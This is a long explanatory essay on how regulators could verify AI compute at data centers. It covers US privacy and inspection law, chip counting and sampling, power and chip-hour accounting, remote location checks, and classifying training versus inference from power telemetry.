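The Supreme Court largely settled whether customers can claim privacy in their bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller, a Georgia man, of running an illegal whiskey distillery had used subpoenas, without a search warrant, to get copies of his checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had given up his claim to privacy by handing them the information. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials,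 which the telephone company needs to connect the call, but distinguished them from the conversation itself.

Congress disliked the result in *Miller* and in 1978 passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which makes federal agencies follow set procedures before they obtain a customer's bank records. The act exempts bank supervisors doing their ordinary work, so an examiner who opens the restaurant's loan file needs neither a warrant nor the restaurant's permission.

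If courts treated a cloud customer like a bank customer, an examiner could see whatever the operator could see. Two later decisions make that less certain.

### What *Carpenter* and *Patel* changed

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies around Detroit obtained 127 days of phone company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. He had given this information to third parties in the same sense that Miller had given his checks to the bank. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the police had carried out a search and would generally need a warrant. The records revealed almost everywhere he had been, and he could hardly avoid creating them, because people need phones and phones contact towers automatically.

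In *Carpenter*, the Court left *Miller* in place for ordinary business records. A bill for 10,000 chips over 30 days looks more like a bank statement than a map of someone's movements, and the customer chose to rent the chips. It is less clear how courts would treat more detailed telemetry. Shortly after *Carpenter*, a federal appeals court considered a city that recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. It held that this was a search because the readings could show what people were doing at home, but that the search was reasonable, partly because the city wasn't collecting the readings to prosecute anyone. Courts protect homes more strongly than data centers, but the more an examiner can infer from power readings, the weaker the argument that they are merely billing records.

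*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) was about the rights of the business that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court didn't question the duty to keep the register, but it struck down the inspection rule, again by five to four, because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment.

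An examiner could comply with *Patel* fairly easily. The government may demand records with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require evidence of a crime, as long as the operator can challenge the subpoena before complying. Few operators would challenge a routine request. But the examiner would lose the advantage of surprise, and a dishonest operator could alter its logs while a judge considered the objection. The Court suggested that police who suspected tampering could guard the hotel register in the meantime. Guarding logs spread across thousands of computers is harder, so an examiner would want a rule requiring the operator to store copies somewhere it can't change them.

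A federal privacy law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, also restricts companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. It protects the contents of customers' files more strongly. The law probably covers rented AI clusters, so unless Congress amends it, an operator can't simply volunteer its customer list to an examiner.

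### Chip-hours and encrypted data

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies these precedents to AI data centers. She distinguishes how much computing a customer used from what the customer was computing. The amount is like the phone numbers in *Smith*. Operators record it to run their businesses, and the government can probably demand it. The content is like the phone conversation, and a customer who encrypts it has a stronger claim to privacy.

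Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose plain, undisputed facts, but they are more suspicious of rules that require it to express an opinion.

| What the government demands | Is it likely to be a search that needs a warrant? | Is it likely to be unlawful compelled speech? |
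| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's name and payment details | No | No |
| Chips rented, hours used, date and size of a training run | No | No |
| Operator's opinion on whether a model could be misused | Depends on whether the operator must inspect customers' data to form one | Possibly, because it requires a judgment |
| Customer's encrypted code and data | Yes | Yes, if the operator must write software to break its own encryption |

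These are one legal scholar's predictions. Lu notes that courts haven't decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy for data they store in the cloud. Orin Kerr, a specialist in the Fourth Amendment, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such an expectation, because it only makes a message hard to understand, as translation does. Lu sides with Kerr's critics, who compare encryption to a lock because a patient investigator can translate a foreign language but can't guess a good key.

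The last row of the table would affect operators that sell confidential computing, because they might have to build a way around their own product to obey a demand for data they can't read. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the court resolved the issue. Lu thinks Apple's argument is stronger for cloud companies facing a general rule, which would weaken security for every customer rather than one suspect.

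Making the operator do the searching wouldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches files for its own reasons, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. Federal law requires online platforms to report any child abuse images they find, but doesn't require them to look. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that choose to look are acting privately. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would similarly require cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers if the companies knew about them.

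This matters for the plan by Heim and colleagues in which operators verify what their customers report. An operator is fairly safe legally if it compares a customer's statement with telemetry it already collects. If a law made the operator open the customer's code to check, a court might well treat that as a government search. If software flags a suspicious training run and no employee reviews it, an official who then opens the data may be starting a new search. Appeals courts have disagreed about this in cases involving flagged images.

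Operators could try to solve the problem by contract. Courts are divided on whether accepting a company's terms of service amounts to consent. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a man who had accepted Microsoft's terms couldn't object when the company scanned his online folders. In an earlier case, an appeals court held that people kept their right to privacy in their emails even though the terms let the provider read them. Consent is in doubt partly because most people never read the terms. A company that rents thousands of chips has lawyers who read them, so a clear clause allowing inspection would probably be stronger evidence of consent.

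These precedents are a weaker guide for the largest workloads because most concern individuals and their phones, emails or homes, whereas the proposals' supporters are most interested in customers that are companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to demand reports from salt producers and held that corporations don't have the same right to privacy as individuals. Companies still have Fourth Amendment rights, but a court might let the government require more from an AI developer than Lu's cases suggest, especially for a safety inspection rather than a criminal investigation.

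Lu recommends that governments mostly limit themselves to usage figures, though she accepts that the easiest information to demand may not be the most closely related to danger.

### Could data centers be treated like mines?

Supporters of stronger inspections can also point to the Supreme Court's rule that officials may inspect a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, on the theory that anyone who enters such a business knows that inspectors will come. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining, and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including commercial trucking.

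The exception applies only if the government has a substantial interest in the industry and needs inspections without warrants to make its rules work. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit what inspectors can do. Mine inspections meet these conditions because Congress required a fixed number of visits each year and set detailed safety standards for inspectors to enforce.

Hotels didn't qualify for the exception in *Patel*, even though they needed licenses and had to follow rules on cleanliness and prices. The Court worried that the exception would otherwise cover almost any business, and it found that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. An operator would say it is much more like a hotel than a mine, because it rents space on its machines to thousands of customers, nearly all of them harmless, and has no long history of federal inspection.

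The lack of history may not be decisive. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which approved the mine inspections, the Court rejected the idea that only old industries could be closely regulated, because the government would then be unable to inspect new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, without warrants. If Congress concluded that very large AI clusters posed comparable risks and wrote a detailed inspection law for them alone, it would have a respectable case for inspecting them without warrants. A few scattered reporting rules for all cloud companies would not be enough.

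The other option is licensing, which Heim and colleagues suggested. Congress could make inspection a condition of running a cluster above a certain size, much as banks accept inspection in return for a charter.

Either approach would help an examiner mainly with what the operator itself holds. Inspectors could read a data center's record of who rented each chip, just as inspectors at a gun shop can read the dealer's record of who bought each gun. But while a gun dealer can unlock every cabinet in the shop, a data center operator can't decrypt a customer's data if the customer keeps the only key, so the inspector couldn't read that data even if the operator complied with every demand.

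## What can an examiner count at a data center?

To run a data center, an operator must know how many chips it has, how much power they draw and whom to bill for them. These facts are the closest an examiner can get to entries in a bank's ledger, and checking them doesn't require reading customers' data.

| Fact | Who records it | How an examiner could check it | Who else could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
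| Number and type of chips | Operator | Count a sample and make sure it works | Chip maker, server builder |
| Serial numbers | Operator, chip maker | Compare labels with the operator's list | Chip maker |
| Location | Operator | Visit, or time the chips' replies to messages | Landlord, chip maker |
| Power drawn | Operator, utility | Compare the operator's meters with its electricity bills | Utility, landlord |
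| Network layout | Operator | Compare the plans with the cables and switch settings | Network installer, customer |
| Hours rented | Operator | Compare the scheduling logs with the invoices | Customer |
| Invoices | Operator, customer | Compare them with payments received | Customer, its bank |

Heim and colleagues found that billing records are very hard for a customer to falsify. But the operator can edit its own billing database, just as Keystone kept loans on its books after selling them. The last column of the table lists the protection against such edits.

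Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that the records are easy to collect but is less sure that they are accurate. Ansari rates billing records and basic power monitoring as usable now, but notes that nobody has tested such reporting against people trying to cheat, and that the EU, Britain and the United States all rely on companies' own figures for how much computing they use.

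### Counting the chips

Most practical proposals for counting chips come from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces these rules, needs to know whether chips exported to, say, Malaysia are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the government, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year.

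The most direct check is a visit. Beforehand, the operator sends a list of serial numbers and a plan of its racks, the metal frames that hold the servers. Inspectors then read the labels on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list and with export filings. The filings show what exporters have shipped, not what is in the building today. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centers it has approved in advance to receive chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could require inventory records from others too.

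The chip maker can confirm that a serial number is genuine and say who first bought the chip. But many chips then pass through server builders, distributors and resellers, so the maker may not know who has them now. A chip with a genuine serial number may now belong to someone else, as Keystone's loans did.

The label can also be on the wrong machine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine the stickers for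 tampering and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

An examiner who works from the operator's list of chips can discover that a listed chip is missing, but not that the operator has left a chip off the list. To find unlisted chips, the examiner has to start at the racks and look up each chip in the list. Even then, the examiner won't find chips in a building they don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting known nuclear facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

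*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would supplement inspections with satellite images, because large data centers are visible from above and give off a lot of heat. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site. An examiner should therefore check the chips an operator has written off as well as the ones it still lists.

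### How many chips are enough?

Suppose the operator has misreported a share *p* of its chips, and the examiner checks *n* chips at random. The chance that any one of them is in order is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips are misreported, an examiner who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are misreported, checking 300 gives a 26% chance, and the examiner needs to check about 3,000 to reach 95%.

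For the 1% case, 300 checks are enough whether the building holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. In the larger building, though, 1% is 1,000 chips. An error of that size hardly affects an estimate of how much computing the operator can do, but 1,000 missing chips matter a great deal if the examiner is looking for smuggling.

Random sampling suits chips and credit card accounts better than it suits business loans. Checking a chip's serial number takes minutes and usually gives a yes or a no, while grading a loan takes much longer. A random sample of 24 loans, the number in the OCC's example, would have only a 21% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the loans in a large portfolio. Bank examiners can make up for small samples by choosing the riskiest loans, but they would have fewer clues about where to look in a rack of identical servers. An examiner with a tip about a particular room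 should start there.

The formula works only if the draws are random and independent, which is difficult in a data center because chips sit together in servers, often eight to a machine. An examiner who opens 38 of these servers and reads every label has checked 304 chips. But if the operator sold whole servers, the examiner has made only 38 independent draws, and the chance of catching a 1% shortfall drops from 95% to 32%. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would be better, though it means opening many more machines.

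An operator that learns the selection a day early can also distort the sample by bringing in chips from another site, where the examiner may later count them again. The examiner can reduce this risk by requiring the operator's full list first, choosing the sample on arrival, and visiting nearby sites on the same day. If inspectors recognize only half of the replicas they examine, they need about 600 checks, not 300, for the same 95% chance.

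Avellar and Grunewald propose another way to draw the sample, which they call random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry, which doesn't exist yet, and give each chip's owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a US embassy or another nearby office. A missed deadline would prompt an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would cause little disruption because data centers replace chips anyway, and cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a supercomputing center that found that about 0.45% were replaced each year.

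That is true only if BIS asks each operator for a few chips. A data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at that rate, so 300 requests would be nearly seven times that number. 300 requests spread across the whole registry could still reveal that 1% of all chips had gone missing, but an examiner would learn very little about any one operator.

Video inspections cost less than visits, but an operator could fake the video with AI. An auditor can make that harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective, and visits, return requests and remote location checks as highly effective. They based these ratings on their own judgment rather than tests, and they seem to overrate visits, given the Super Micro case.

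### Power bills and chip-hours

A data center's utility measures its electricity use to bill for it, so the utility has a reason to measure accurately regardless of what the operator tells the examiner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power a data center draws with what its declared chips should need.

Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, needs at most 1.5 kilowatts. An operator that declares 10,000 chips should never draw more than 15 megawatts. If the utility's meter shows 18, the operator would need to explain the extra 3 megawatts, which could run another 2,000 chips. A reading of 12 megawatts is harder to interpret, because some of the chips may be missing or just idle. An examiner can't detect small discrepancies in either direction, because one percent of the chips would use 0.15 megawatts,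 and the cooling load could easily change by more than that between a cool day and a hot one.

The utility can't always supply the readings an examiner needs. If one meter serves several tenants, the examiner needs the landlord's readings. Some data centers generate their own electricity from gas, and for those the best outside record may be the gas supplier's. Regulators already collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues note that the EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use.

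An examiner can compare the chip count with the invoices in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. An operator with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and each must be recorded as rented out, used by the operator itself, idle or out of service. If an AI developer rents 15,000 of the chips throughout and a bank rents 200, they account for 32.8 million chip-hours. The operator must explain the other 10.4 million. If it says those chips were idle, the power readings for their racks should be low, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. This record is probably the closest thing an operator has to a balance sheet, because the chip-hours in the four categories must add up to the total available.

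Customers can confirm their own part of the total, much as borrowers can confirm a loan balance. A customer would normally object if the operator billed it for too many hours, but one that wants to hide a large training run would confirm an invoice that shows too few. An AI developer that trains models on its own machines has no outside customer to confirm the hours, so the examiner has to rely mainly on the chip count and the power bills.

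### From chip-hours to operations

Rules for AI developers usually refer to the number of operations used to train a model, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. President Biden's revoked order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or a workload has used, and the basic formula is

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds.

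Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and the customer achieves 40% of that on average. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

If the chips had run at their peak the whole time, the total would have been about 8 × 10^25. The customer can't have used more than that on those chips, however many workloads it ran.

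The ceiling is more reliable than the estimate because it leaves out the share of peak speed achieved, which is the hardest number to check. An examiner can verify the chip count by inspection and the hours from invoices, and the chip maker publishes the peak speed. Chips fall short of that peak because they wait for data or for one another and sometimes break down. If the share were 30%, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^25.

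The operator may be able to measure the share. Heim and colleagues list several sources, including counters inside the chips, the flow of data in and out of memory, and power draw. But power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, and operators can't always read the counters when a customer controls the whole machine. Ansari adds that chip makers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering, and cites an estimate that secure meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If an operator has no measurement, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a standard assumed share. That makes reports from different operators easier to compare, but not necessarily more accurate.

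*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious check. Examiners would estimate total computing from power meters and other sensors, then see whether the declared workloads add up to it. They would need to know how efficiently each workload could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem.

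Even the ceiling depends on what counts as an operation, because a chip calculates faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If the customer in the example used 8-bit numbers, its ceiling would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold in Biden's order. US export rules adjust for this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. The result, called total processing performance, is about 15,800 for the H100 with either length. A threshold that counts only operations needs a similar rule, or the examiner should always base the ceiling on the chip's fastest setting.

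The network layout can lower the maximum size of a single workload. The 10,000 chips can all train the same model efficiently if they form one tightly connected cluster, but this is much harder if they are in ten groups with slow links between them. The examiner can compare the operator's network plans with the switch settings and trace a sample of the cables. The customer can also confirm the layout, because its engineers need to know which chips can communicate quickly. But the operator can change some of the layout through software, so a plan that was correct on the day of the visit may be wrong a week later.

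### Customers who use two operators

Each operator can calculate a firm ceiling only for its own machines, but a customer can rent from two operators. Suppose it rents 10,000 chips from each for 90 days. Counting 16-bit operations, each operator calculates a ceiling of about 8 × 10^25 and correctly reports that the customer stayed below 10^26 on its machines. Together, the two clusters could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The customer can use both clusters for one model without connecting them, by training it partway on one, then copying it to the other and continuing there.

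Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", breaking up a large bank transaction to avoid an automatic report. They suggest that operators record the rate of computing available to each customer as well as the total. Biden's order set a separate threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at full speed, so an official might reasonably want to know about it before the total became large. Operators also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster. A large transfer in the middle of a rental could mean that a customer is moving a half-trained model, but it could equally be a backup.

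The more direct solution is for operators to pool their records. US banks share information about suspected fraud, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that operators build a similar system. Someone would then have to recognize that two accounts belong to the same customer, which is difficult if the customer rents through different companies. The pool would also miss any machines the customer owned.

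### Checking a chip's location from a distance

An examiner may be able to check where a chip is without visiting it. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a message from a server in Singapore within one millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server. A slow reply can't prove that the chip is farther away, in China for example, because the message may have taken an indirect route or the operator may have added a delay.

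Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on machines they rented as ordinary customers. Using 168 measuring devices on a public network, they placed one Nvidia chip within 44 kilometers of its stated data center and ruled out all 11 other locations they tried. They could place an older chip only within 270 kilometers, because the nearest device was farther away. In another test, the measurements were so loose that they were consistent with both Sofia, where the machine was supposed to be, and Reykjavik.

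A dishonest operator could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer messages for a chip somewhere else, so the examiner needs proof that the reply came from the right chip. Alpay and Alpay used small differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads memory as a fingerprint. This fingerprint distinguished two chips without error, but they were different models. They rely on earlier research for evidence that fingerprints can distinguish two chips of the same model.

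An examiner could use the same approach by renting machines without identifying itself. That would be a good way to catch an operator that bills for one type of chip and supplies another. It would be less useful for finding smuggled chips, because the operator decides which machines to rent out and can refuse to run the test.

Checks built into the chips could cover many more machines. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1m to develop the software and $2.5m to $12.5m a year to run the servers that message the chips and time their replies. They warn that an operator might use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool a system that converts typical internet delays into distances, although no line can carry a signal faster than light. Someone could also take over one of the servers. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply, so the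 method misses chips that smugglers divert before anyone installs them.

Some companies already track their chips. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Google tracked the location of AI chips across its data centers for security. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the number Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

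The requirement is a change for Nvidia, which had opposed tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). It came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Congress. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that the company had followed the export rules.

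Congress may require location checks for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which would do this, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and by November senators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

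The draft bill lists three possible ways to check a chip's location: inspections, timed signals and statements from the companies. If the Commerce Department relied only on company statements, an examiner would have little more than the operator's own list.

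## Can an examiner tell what the machines are being used for?

A chip count, a power bill and an invoice can show that a customer had enough computing to train a very large model, but not that it did so, because it could have used the same chips to answer questions with an existing model. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running from outside signs, such as power use, without reading its code or data. If it works, an examiner can learn something about a job even when the operator can't decrypt the customer's data, because an encrypted job still draws power.

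### Why different jobs leave different traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the chips first run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions, a step called the forward pass. In the backward pass, they calculate how much each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to its mistakes. An optimizer update then adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. Answering questions requires only the forward pass.

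The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that training on a page of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the page through the model. The optimizer update is even easier to recognize. Gargiulo and Kulp explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip does less calculating and its power draw dips.

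Inference has a different pattern. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's calculating units busy and draws more power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each token. The load follows user demand instead of repeating on a fixed cycle.

Training is easier to spot when it uses many chips. Chips that are training the same model have to combine their results after each batch, so they all calculate and then wait at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power falls by roughly 30% during each exchange, about once a second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the pattern in eight servers that were training a model with 70 billion weights. Their power draw formed a square wave, with regular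 drops across all eight. The drops can be much larger in a large modern cluster, which may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). An ordinary cloud data center runs so many small, unrelated jobs that its total power changes only over minutes or hours.

The same difference affects how much spare power an operator has. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training peaked within about 3% of the maximum rated power, while inference left about 21% unused even though individual servers had high peaks.

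| Job | Power | Chip use | Network traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on many chips | Regular swings, shared by all the chips | High and fairly constant from minute to minute | Heavy, repeating exchanges between servers; little contact with the internet |
| Inference | Follows users' demand | Variable | Requests and answers pass in and out all day |
| Scientific simulation | Depends on the program | Often uses longer, more precise numbers than AI does | Depends on the program |

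Much of the information in the last column never leaves the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. It adds that a cluster of 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which isn't enough to identify a building as an AI data center. An examiner with only monthly electricity bills would therefore learn very little about the type of job. The examiner needs the operator's telemetry, sensors inside the building, or a power meter fast enough to record swings in power draw.

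### Comparing the job with the declaration

Heim and colleagues propose that the operator do most of this work. The operator would first list the few hardware setups it sells that could train an advanced model efficiently. It would then run known jobs on each setup, record their telemetry, and use the recordings to build a classifier, software that assigns a new job to a category. The classifier could be a neural network or just a set of thresholds.

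Suppose a customer then asks for 10,000 tightly connected chips. The operator verifies the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for, and the customer declares that it will run a chatbot. While the job runs, the classifier compares the telemetry with that declaration. The operator investigates if the chips show steady use, heavy traffic between servers and almost no contact with the internet, or if the classifier's result is inconclusive.

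A doubtful result doesn't necessarily mean the customer lied. The chatbot company may be testing a new model overnight on a large batch of stored questions, which looks more regular than daytime traffic. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve finished models, is a harder case. The model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones, so much of the computing is inference even though its purpose is training. The declaration form would need a category for reinforcement learning, or honest customers would keep failing the check.

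An examiner would test the operator's classifications much as a bank examiner tests loan grades, by sampling declarations and judging each one afresh. This is possible only if the operator has kept the telemetry.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that recognized ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted this was accurate enough, because a mistake could lead to an innocent customer being reported to a regulator. Bank examiners accept a similar error rate in loan grades, since the OCC asks them to look for a cause only when more than about 5% of sampled loans have the wrong grade. But changing one loan's grade usually affects the bank little, while a false report could put a customer under investigation.

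Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the test jobs were probably more uniform than those in a commercial data center, because researchers had run most of them themselves, on a few kinds of machine. They added that the traces change as developers buy new chips and find new ways to train models. A classifier therefore needs new examples periodically, whereas the signs of a struggling restaurant have changed little since 2001.

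### What the 2026 experiments found

Gargiulo and Kulp wanted a measurement that doesn't depend on the operator's software, so they clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data center chip, and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 publicly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

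Their classifier first separates AI jobs from other jobs, then separates training from inference. In tests on models it hadn't been trained on, it chose the right one of these three categories 97% of the time. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%, because training made up 510 of the 930 recordings. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one reading in 256, so the probe's extreme speed was mostly unnecessary.

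The test was favorable in one respect, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, the step that is easiest to recognize. On a large cluster, where a full cycle can take longer than five seconds, an examiner would have to record for longer to be sure of capturing a complete update.

Nvidia chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and so on, and software can read these counters once a second without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, a recent data center model. The runs were 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 others, such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

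Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked well on new hardware. When they built it from eight chip types and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time on ordinary jobs. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a similar result for new models. A check built only from recordings of Meta's Llama models in training also recognized the training of Qwen, a Chinese family of models. It distinguished Llama and Qwen training from inference and from the training of an image classifier, but BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary.

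A classifier with 98% accuracy could still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, because most jobs are not the ones an examiner is looking for. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose an operator has 1,000 jobs that customers declared as something other than training, and 20 of them are really training. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag about 20 training jobs and 30 others, so three in five flags would be wrong.

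The choice between the two methods also depends on who is being checked. An operator can use the built-in counters to check a customer, because it controls the software that reads them. For the same reason, an examiner can't rely on them to check the operator. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need chips with counters that the operator can't alter, and software that the examiner can authenticate. The examiner's own clamp avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the chip's power cable and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require inspectors to monitor the site continuously.

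Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked the narrower question of whether machines are running the work their operator declared. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like from reference recordings and raises an alarm at anything else. It doesn't try to recognize training, so an examiner can build it without collecting examples of every forbidden job.

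Kimpson put a current probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Every second, the monitor checked a five-second stretch of current, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive checks failed. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes in declared inference. The monitor found all 188 that he scored, typically within three seconds, though he counts as found 47 that began when an alarm was already on. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

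That last figure is weak evidence about false alarms during inference, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered prompts for less than half an hour. The one alarm came while it was idle. Having no false alarms in so little inference time is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

An alarm also means only that the chip was doing something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on non-AI calculations, which no one would call dangerous. When he left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it. The same work can also look different from one day to the next. In a rough check, a reference taken from four minutes of one recording flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A busy cloud company serves many models to many customers and often changes the models, so keeping its reference complete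 could be a large job.

Any of these methods can become less accurate when an operator disguises its work or taints the reference recording. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording being made and later test the monitor by running some training to see whether the alarm goes off.

### 27,000 false alarms a day

One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip. If an examiner monitored 10,000 chips separately and each had the same rate, the daily total would be

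10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms.

That is about 19 a minute, and no inspection team could follow them up. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one alarm. If all the chips were serving answers and the true rate were Kimpson's upper limit of 6.3 an hour, the total would be about 1.5 million a day. The true total could also be far below 27,000.

To get down to one false alarm a day across all 10,000 chips in the building, each chip would have to average one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by watching a single chip, but the whole building produces 10,000 chip-days of data every day. If the alarms on different chips were independent, three days without any would show with 95% confidence that the rate was low enough. The difficulty would be making sure that all the chips did only declared work for those three days.

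The examiner could also monitor fewer chips. In the earlier sampling example, 300 randomly chosen chips had a 95% chance of including at least one misused chip if 1% were misused. Putting probes on only 300 chips would save 9,700 probes and reduce the false alarms to about 800 a day, which is still too many to investigate one by one.

Combining the signals from many chips is more promising, because a large training run should affect thousands of chips at once, while a random false alarm affects only one. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, 27,000 a day would put about three of the 10,000 chips in alarm at any moment. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would put roughly 1,000 in alarm together. If the examiner responded only when at least 50 chips were in alarm at once, random false alarms would almost never trigger a response.

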